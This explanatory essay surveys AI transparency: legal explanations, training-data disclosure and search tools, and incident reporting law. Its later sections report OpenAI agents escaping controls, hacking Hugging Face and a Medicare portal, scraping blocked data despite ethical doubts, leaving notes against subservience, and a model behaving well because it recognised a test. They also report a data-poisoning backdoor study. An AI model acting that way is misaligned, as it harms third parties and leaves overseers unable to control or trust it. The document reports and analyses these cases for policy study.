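The argument in Esposito's *Transparency versus explanation* (2021) seems to fit courts particularly well. A judge has to justify a ruling with legal reasons but doesn't have to describe the thought process behind it, and the losing side appeals against those reasons. If an algorithm could produce clear legal reasons for its decisions, its hidden calculations would be no more of an obstacle than a judge's hidden thoughts.

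She then suggests that the trouble with machines in law may be that they explain "too much, and too precisely", which is a separate problem from opacity. Legal arguments are often ambiguous, and lawyers contest a decision by proposing another reasonable interpretation of the same rule. In her view, an algorithm doesn't interpret anything. Its explanation describes a series of formal steps, so someone can point out an error in a step but can't challenge an interpretation.

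The lender's three-coefficient score shows what she means. It takes off 10 points for each late payment, and an applicant can dispute only how many payments were late. If they were late because the applicant was in hospital, the score cannot take that into account. A human official could ask whether the rule was meant to count a payment missed in hospital as late.

Part of this argument is out of date. Esposito thought in 2021 that machines had trouble producing ambiguous arguments, but language models can now write several competing interpretations of a rule in seconds. It is less clear whether a judge's choice among these interpretations would still be the judge's own if a model had drafted the reasons.

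A precise explanation may also fail to justify a decision. Esposito (2023), in *Explaining Machines*, highlights legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's point that to contest a decision, people need a legal justification, which is different from a technical explanation. If a lender accurately reports that an applicant's postcode lowered their score, the applicant knows what happened, but the lender still has to show that using the postcode was lawful.

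### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for a human to intervene, express a view and contest the decision. Esposito thinks an explanation should help people do these things. She also cites guidance from European data protection authorities that companies don't have to provide a complex explanation of their algorithms or disclose them in full.

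In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice clarified what companies have to tell people about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because people couldn't readily understand either. The Court suggested that a company might show the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

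Telling the refused borrower that a debt ratio of 36 per cent would have brought approval is close to what the Court had in mind. So the ruling supports Esposito's view that an explanation should be brief and suited to the person who receives it. But the words "actually applied" add a condition missing from her account of what makes an explanation succeed. A clear and satisfying story about late payments would not comply with the ruling if the company had relied on the postcode.

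The Court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This works better for a formula that a company is keeping secret than for a neural network that even the company can't interpret.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, can apply even when a person makes the decision using a system's output, whereas GDPR Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness. Someone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The loan officer would therefore have to explain how much the network's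 output had counted, but the article doesn't require the officer to explain how the neurons produced it.

Esposito found further support in the AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed in September 2022. Victims of an opaque system often can't prove how it caused the damage. Under certain conditions, the directive would have allowed courts to presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output, unless the company rebutted this. She read this as a move from requiring transparency to requiring convincing explanations.

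That reading was somewhat generous, because the proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It never became law. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and planned to withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year. The EU's revised rules on defective products, adopted in 2024, cover software and contain similar presumptions. They also include a duty to disclose evidence, so companies have an opportunity to explain and there is a means of checking what they say.

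### What Esposito and Tegmark each mean by control

Tegmark and Esposito both let opaque models do the learning, and neither expects ordinary people to read the result. Tegmark wants to extract what the network has learned and run it as a verified program, while Esposito would keep running the network and use it, or another program, to explain its decisions.

Tegmark worries about systems more capable than people, which might exploit any gap in their constraints. Esposito considers the fear of machines rebelling groundless, because machines have no desires, and worries more about bias, misuse and systems carrying out instructions in ways nobody intended. She thinks people control a system if they can question it and contest what it does, whereas Tegmark requires proof that it can't do what they have forbidden.

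A proof has a clear advantage over an explanation when the machine's account of itself might be false. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however persuasive the system that wrote it may be, while a person can easily accept a false explanation. A proof can also cover cases that nobody has asked about. The argument that a late payment never turns a refusal into an approval is a small proof that holds for every possible borrower. A proof can also be checked before a system is used, whereas a drone's explanation of why it flew into an airliner comes too late to prevent the collision.

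But Tegmark's kind of control depends on a specification, and people often discover what they should have specified only when someone objects. If a verified program refused the borrower who was in hospital, the proof would confirm that the program had followed the lender's rules, but the borrower's complaint is that those rules make no allowance for illness. To contest the refusal effectively, the borrower needs a reason to dispute and someone with the authority to change the decision.

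## What can openness about training data achieve?

Even if nobody can interpret a model, people may be able to find out what data it was trained on. In the pneumonia study, a doctor who knew that asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment could have predicted the model's most dangerous mistake without looking at its weights. People can also use training data to resolve questions that are very hard to answer from the weights, such as whether a model was trained on the questions in a test.

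The patient records showed that fewer asthma patients died, but not why. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that anyone who publishes a dataset should answer a standard list of questions, much as manufacturers publish datasheets for electronic components. The questions cover why people made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. A datasheet for the pneumonia records could have included a warning that the outcomes depended on treatment.

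Voluntary documentation is patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study which found that only 44 per cent of models on the sharing site Hugging Face had a model card, which is similar to dataset documentation but describes a model.

Few developers of language models publish the training data itself. A model is fully open if its developer releases the training data and code along with the weights. Two examples are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Apertus, from the Swiss National AI Institute.

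### Matching an output to its training text

Even when training data is published, no one can read all of it. One version of OLMo was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, or very roughly 3.5 trillion words. A person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would need about 28,000 years to finish.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of this text in seconds. When OLMo answers a question, the tool highlights the parts of the answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

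The search relies on a sorted list. Suppose the entire training data were "the cat sat on the mat". The list would contain every ending of this text in alphabetical order:

- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

If the model writes "the mat was red", the program finds where that phrase would go, just after "the mat". The longest match is always next to this place, so the program only has to check the neighbouring entries. It repeats this from each later word of the answer, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Even with 4.6 trillion entries, binary search finds the right place in about 42 steps.

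Most matches are everyday phrases, so OLMoTrace keeps only those whose tokens are least likely to occur together by chance, which tend to be long or unusual. Answers in Liu and colleagues' test averaged 458 tokens. For an answer of that length, OLMoTrace keeps 23 matches and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search took about 4.5 seconds on average.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle dated from the 1962 World's Fair, and users could open a web page with the same words to judge whether the page was reliable. In another, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and its phrase "I'm going on an adventure" also appeared in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

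### Why a match does not prove a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an output. The tool found ten documents with the Space Needle sentence, so OLMo would probably have written it even if any one of them had been missing. The model may also have learned the fact from pages that worded it differently, which a search for exact words can't find.

Small changes to a copied passage can also hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on code with some names changed. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point scale than a competing method at ranking the true source first. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many other programs share.

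A document causes an output, in the usual sense, if the model would have answered differently without it. Developers could test this by retraining the model without the document, but they couldn't do that for each of 3.2 billion documents. Influence functions instead estimate what retraining would show. Training on a document pushes each weight slightly up or down, and a similar calculation shows which pushes make a given output more likely.

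In a model with two weights, raising the first might make the output more likely at a rate of 2, while raising the second might make it less likely at a rate of 1. A document that pushed the weights by 3 and 1 would score 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so it probably contributed to the output. One that pushed them by −1 and 2 would score −4. The full method also corrects for how the rest of the data would have pushed the weights back.

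In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used influence functions to estimate which training passages most affected the output of models with up to 52 billion weights. These passages tended to share words with the output in small models, but were more often related to it by theme in the largest ones. Text matching may therefore miss more of the influences on larger models. The researchers could search only part of the training data, and Liu and colleagues consider the method impractical for trillions of tokens because it takes too much computation.

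*TRAK* (2023) introduced a way to estimate, with less computation than earlier methods, how much each training text affects a model's output. It was tested on a language model that had learned new facts from a collection of short texts. An ordinary word search was better at finding the texts that stated a given fact. But when the researchers deleted the texts TRAK had chosen and retrained the model, the model got more of the facts wrong than when they deleted the texts the word search had chosen, or even the texts labelled as stating those facts. A model can evidently learn a fact partly from texts that don't state it.

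### Test questions and private text

A model trained on a test's questions can score well on that test without being able to solve new problems. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it tried to remove test questions from the data, but a bug left some in, and training again would have cost too much. The researchers searched for the overlaps and recalculated the scores without the affected questions, which made little difference on most tests. Outsiders couldn't repeat this check without the data, whereas anyone can search a fully open model's training data for test questions.

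The results still need interpretation. OLMo correctly answered a question from a 2024 American mathematics exam, the AIME, and OLMoTrace found one step of its working, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things out of ten, word for word in the training data. The same calculation appears in many unrelated exercises, so the match doesn't show that OLMo had seen the exam question. Finding the question itself would be much stronger evidence.

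Models can also repeat private text. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues picked 1,800 outputs from GPT-2 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 of them were. One contained a person's name, email address, phone number and postal address. Unusually high confidence in a passage suggests that the model has memorised it, but the team had OpenAI search the training data to confirm this.

### Gaps, biases and planted data

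C4 is a large collection of web text that Google made from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Google dropped any page that contained a word from a list of offensive words. Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that this filter had removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English, compared with about 6 per cent of those in White-aligned English. Anyone who knows this has a reason to test whether models trained on C4 are worse at African American English. The percentages don't show how much worse a model would be, since its developer may have added other data.

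Openness can also lead developers to correct the data. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a public index of web images that companies had used to train image generators. LAION, the organisation behind the index, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024. This did not change the models already trained on the old version.

Planted data is harder to find. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in 2025 that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The same number worked on every model size they tested, up to 13 billion weights, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text.

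If someone hid 250 documents among the 3.2 billion in OLMo's training data, an inspector would have to read about nine million at random to have a 50% chance of finding one. Once people suspect a particular phrase, a text search could find every copy in seconds. Open data is therefore more useful for investigating odd behaviour than for ruling out sabotage in advance.

### Copyright claims

To bring a copyright claim, an author first has to know that a developer copied their book. How the developer got the copy can matter too. In 2025, an American judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use, which needs no permission, but that this didn't excuse the library of pirated copies the company had built. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over about half a million books. Nobody could have discovered from a model's weights where those copies came from.

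The law on training AI with copyrighted work is unsettled. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors asked a judge for permission to appeal his ruling that Meta's training on their work was fair use, because other rulings had diverged. Disclosure can show what a developer copied, but a court still has to decide whether the copying was lawful.

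### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content when they release a new model in the EU. Developers must use a three-part template that covers general information about the model and its data, the sources of the data, and the handling of copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

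The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says that the summary should help copyright holders and people whose personal data developers have used, as well as researchers and companies that build on the models. To protect trade secrets, it requires less detail about some sources than others. Developers must name large public datasets but can describe private ones in general terms unless their use is publicly known. For data copied from websites by automatic programs called crawlers, they must list the domain names that supplied the most content, up to the top 10 per cent of all domains. (Smaller companies can list fewer.)

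Developers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than a billion tokens, between a billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Open Future, a digital policy group, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission chose these ranges over the precise figures it had proposed. The ranges are so coarse that Maynard, comparing eleven summaries, found GPT-5.5 in the same box as an open model with only three billion weights.

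According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but it won't check whether the developer used a particular work. The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders who ask, but this is voluntary.

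### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dates from 2 September, the day before the model's European release. OpenAI selected the largest size range for every kind of data, which is more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video. It used some of the audio and video as transcripts or captions.

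OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't specify which editions it used. Under domain names, it lists only kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". The Commission's notice calls for this information in "summarised narrative form", which may partly excuse OpenAI, but a footnote requires actual domain names such as example.com.

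In its EU summary, OpenAI gives the collection period for crawled data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. Its disclosure under Californian law puts the start of its data collection around 2018, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Both dates could be right if the older pages came from someone else's archive, but the EU summary doesn't explain the difference.

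A novelist with a website could learn from the summary how to keep OpenAI's crawler away in future, but not whether Astra had trained on their writing.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, is more informative in most respects. The grades in the last row come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that applies Blankvoort and colleagues' 242 checks to published summaries.

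| | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | 18, with links and a full list online |
| Websites crawled | Kinds of site only | Box ticked, no details |
| Data from users | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | None |
| AI-generated data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | Box ticked, no details |
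| Transparency and usefulness | C+ and D+ | B+ and A+ |

The Swiss institute also changed how it built the model because of copyright and privacy concerns. It excluded datasets with restrictive licences and removed text collected as far back as 2013 from websites that had since opted out of AI crawling. It trained the model to predict only about 49 of every 50 tokens, which makes long passages harder to memorise. The institute claims that this prevents the model from memorising anything longer than 50 tokens word for word. That seems too strong, because a model can sometimes guess a token it wasn't trained to predict.

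### Are developers complying?

Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five public summaries of training data in January 2026. That August, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most summaries were vague and hard to find, and that no developer had named the websites it crawled. The lab has since found 80 summaries and believes another 46 models need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

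The prospect of fines seems to have had some effect. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began but more than seven months after the model's European release.

The highest grades mostly went to small developers with open data, such as the French company Pleias. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have not scored above C+ on either measure. These grades are the lab's judgements. The AI Office is now investigating whether developers have complied, and it may be more lenient.

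### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary covering 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, how much data they contain, when it was collected, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

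Elon Musk's company xAI sued days before the law took effect. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

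California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare AI systems and judge where the systems' biases might come from. It adds that xAI has not identified a specific secret the law would require it to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute supports the law, and argues in its 2026 brief in *xAI v. Bonta* that transparency laws can break up companies' "information monopolies".

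In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law remains in force, and Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

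A complete list of sources could well save a rival time and money, so xAI's concern is reasonable. That concern is much less convincing for a summary as general as OpenAI's, but such a summary is also of little use to an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from a particular drawing. The details that would answer the illustrator's question would often help a competitor too.

### The same data can produce different models

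Even complete data would not determine how a model behaves. Training also depends on the developer's choices and on the random numbers that the weights start from. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google reported training several models to detect an eye disease from photographs, using the same data and changing only the random numbers. The models did about equally well on the usual test, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

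Training data is harder to interpret when it includes text from other AI models. If GPT-5.5 memorised a sentence from a novel and repeated it, the sentence could enter Astra's training data as AI-generated text, with no sign of the novelist. A model can even pass on traits that a person reading its output couldn't detect. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model then chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. This worked only when the two models had the same or very similar starting points.

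People therefore still need to test a model to find out how it behaves. But a search of the training data can establish that a developer used a particular book or test question, which is enough for many copyright and contamination disputes. Such a search requires access to the data, which the summaries mandated by law don't provide.

Developers could offer such searches without publishing their data. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace works for any model if the company running it has the full training data. An author could submit a passage and learn whether the dataset contained it, while the rest of the data stayed secret. Someone independent would have to check that the company was searching all of its data. The tool would also need limits on what it displayed, since Liu and colleagues warn that it can expose copyrighted and personal text.

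## What can openness about deployment achieve?

People can learn a good deal about an AI system from how an organisation uses it, even if nobody can read its weights or search its training data. The organisation can disclose where it uses the system, how the system did in tests, what it may do unsupervised and what has gone wrong. It can also tell people when they are dealing with a machine. If the lender with the three-neuron network disclosed all of this, different people could act on each part:

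| What the lender discloses | Who can act on it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A network decides on its loans | A regulator or a borrowers' group | Ask for approval rates by group, or send in invented applications |
| The network's test results, including failures | Another bank that wants to buy it | Refuse, or add a check where it did badly |
| The network can refuse a loan with no officer involved | The regulator | Require an officer to review refusals |
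| In May it scored 400 people on the wrong data | Those people, and lenders with the same software | Apply again, or look for the same fault |
| The "adviser" in the chat window is a program | The applicant | Ask for a person, or hold back private details |

### Registers and notices

Amsterdam and Helsinki began publishing registers of the algorithms they use in 2020. Each entry describes a system's purpose, data and human supervision. The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022, which had about a thousand entries by 2025. A journalist or councillor can use a register to find out that a system exists. But registers rely on agencies to write their own entries, and agencies don't always do so. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, and by that November it held nine records. The government added 14 in December, after the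 Guardian reported how few there were.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This covers the lender's chat window but not the network that scores the application, because the applicant never interacts with that network. Another part of the Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

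Telling people that they are dealing with a machine can change what they do. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as well as skilled human staff. When it said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. The customers evidently cared, though it's not clear that knowing helped them choose better, since the offer was the same either way. The result also shows why a company might prefer not to tell customers.

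### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score how likely applications for childcare benefit were to contain errors. Staff checked the riskiest applications by hand. Over the years the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small paperwork mistakes, and many had to repay everything they had received. Some owed tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

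One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority. A public list of the model's inputs would have exposed the problem years earlier to a regulator with the power to stop it, without anyone having to examine the model's weights.

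Figures on who the model flagged would have helped too. Suppose one applicant in ten was not a Dutch citizen, but three in ten of those flagged were not. The model would then have flagged non-citizens at nearly four times the rate of citizens. An outsider can work that out without knowing the inputs, and the difference would still show up if the model had used something closely linked to nationality instead of nationality itself. The authority would also have had to publish how many flagged parents had done nothing wrong, because a difference in rates doesn't by itself prove that the model was mistaken.

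Other disclosures would have helped parents much less. A notice saying "a computer selected your application" would have given them little to contest. Amnesty International (2021) reports in *Xenophobic Machines* that even the staff who checked the applications got no reason for a high score. A register entry could still have truthfully stated that a person reviewed every flagged case.

The repayment rule caused much of the harm, and no description of the model would have revealed it. Officials read the law as requiring parents to pay back the whole benefit after a small error, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. The model also did not select every victim, since in some investigations officials suspected all the parents who used a particular childcare agency.

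Some people knew what was wrong well before it stopped. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised it to compensate one group of parents. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same group's case that August. The parents got compensation only at the end of 2019, after a long campaign by journalists and members of parliament.

### System cards and the EU's code of practice

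A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran, how the model behaved and what safeguards it added. Companies that build on the model can use the card to decide where the model needs supervision. For example, after OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, a company that relies on reading its agents' reasoning could keep the older model or limit what the new one may do unsupervised.

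The developer chooses the tests reported in a system card, and the results go out of date. OpenAI describes system cards as giving safety metrics at launch, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, and it set up a separate web page to update some of them. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Sheahan (2026), an OpenAI researcher, accepts in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only once the public is using a model, and proposes having reasoning models look for them in users' responses.

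Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, developers give most of the information to officials instead of the public. They can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, developers of the most powerful models give the EU's AI Office, which can impose fines, a report on each model's risks and tests. They must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. They have to publish summaries of their risk reports only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

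### OpenAI's nineteen cases

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their controls and broke into parts of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI then searched its older training and test runs for similar behaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. The agent questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but went ahead. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, which could reinforce the behaviour because training makes rewarded behaviour more common. Yoshua Bengio suspects that earlier rewards for cheating led to the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI says it has since improved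 its grading, blocked live internet access during training and testing, and extended its monitoring.

A rival developer could use this report to check its own graders. It would not have to understand how either company's model works.

The reports don't show how common such behaviour is. Some give a count, such as the 27 times that an unreleased Astra model left notes for itself, some with instructions not to be subservient. But readers can't work out a rate from nineteen cases in billions of runs unless they know how thoroughly OpenAI searched and what it left out. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One case can affect several organisations, so the two numbers don't conflict, but the public list is evidently incomplete.

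OpenAI also decides what counts as an incident. The scheme is voluntary, as Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, so the company can withhold cases, and it had already withheld one. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules for reporting such cases.

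OpenAI published the rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosure. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) gives the deadlines as six business days for a case that is ready to publish and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other organisations generally go on a slower track, although these are often the cases outsiders most need to know about quickly.

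### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
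|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and senior cybersecurity officials find out | 92 |

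The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public four days later.

In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. The main problem with the delay was that, for nearly twelve weeks, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it, and the people able to repair it didn't know it was there. Once they had seen the email, they confirmed the weakness in four days, including a weekend.

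A reporting deadline would have removed only some of this delay, because most legal deadlines run from the day a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to do that. Under a 15-day deadline starting on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Only better monitoring could have shortened the time before discovery. OpenAI says its current systems would have caught the activity and called in staff at once, as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

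OpenAI explained that it had waited to tell the government because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. That is understandable, but Services Australia could have started looking for a security hole in its own website without one. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI also caused a delay by writing to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody at Services Australia noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Albanese objected to both the lateness and the choice of inbox. The breach has since led to a government taskforce and a review, and has strengthened the case for an Australian AI safety law in 2027.

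OpenAI judged that a fourth Australian incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, fell below its disclosure threshold because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Information Age reports that the same agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. Although a failed attempt may do no harm, another agency with a similar website would probably want to know about it.

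### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the best-known American law on such incidents, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Starting in 2027, the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries of the reports.

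The Hugging Face hack was an obvious early test of California's AI safety law, but the state decided that it didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is because of how the law defines a reportable incident. The definition includes loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody can fall outside both categories.

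OpenAI responded to the hack by asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A less prominent part of SB 53 may suit the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches better, because both happened during internal training or testing, before any customer was involved. It requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). But the summaries go to Californian officials, who have no duty under this provision to warn an Australian agency.

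Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to evaluate models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar ones passed in New York and Illinois. New York's law requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

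### Are developers becoming less open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, reports that it fell to 40. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after deployment.

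The drop looks worse than it was. The 2025 edition changed the questions, and it also changed the companies. Five that had averaged 63 left the index, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22. Nine companies appear in both years:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
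| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Average | 55 | 49 |

The average score for these nine companies fell by 6 points rather than 18, and the new questions may explain part of that fall. Still, seven of the nine scored lower, and the drops at Meta and Mistral are too large for the new questions alone to explain.

Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, not on pressures that affect the whole industry. The type of customer may matter too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest for openness about how they build their models. A business customer can ask for documents before it signs a contract, which someone using a free chatbot can't do. But there are only four such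 companies, so IBM's score of 95 has a large effect on the comparison.

### Seeing without the power to act

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, argue that people expect too much of transparency. Seeing a system is different from understanding it, and people who understand it may have no power over whoever runs it. If an organisation has nothing to fear from exposure, disclosure changes nothing and may leave people more cynical. An organisation can also hide important facts among unimportant ones. Ananny and Crawford add that disclosure often leaves individuals to do work that belongs to regulators, and that a system can change after people have looked at it. They recommend examining the people, rules and institutions around the code as well as the code itself.

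The Dutch case supports most of this. The repayment rule was not part of the code. The Ombudsman's report was public, but the parents it described waited more than two years for compensation.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied disclosure policies in many fields for *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found that disclosure works when people get the information as they make a decision, and when the organisation notices and responds to what those people do. For example, Los Angeles restaurants have to post their hygiene grade where customers can see it on the way in. A diner can avoid a restaurant with a C without understanding food safety, and the owner loses money until the grade improves.

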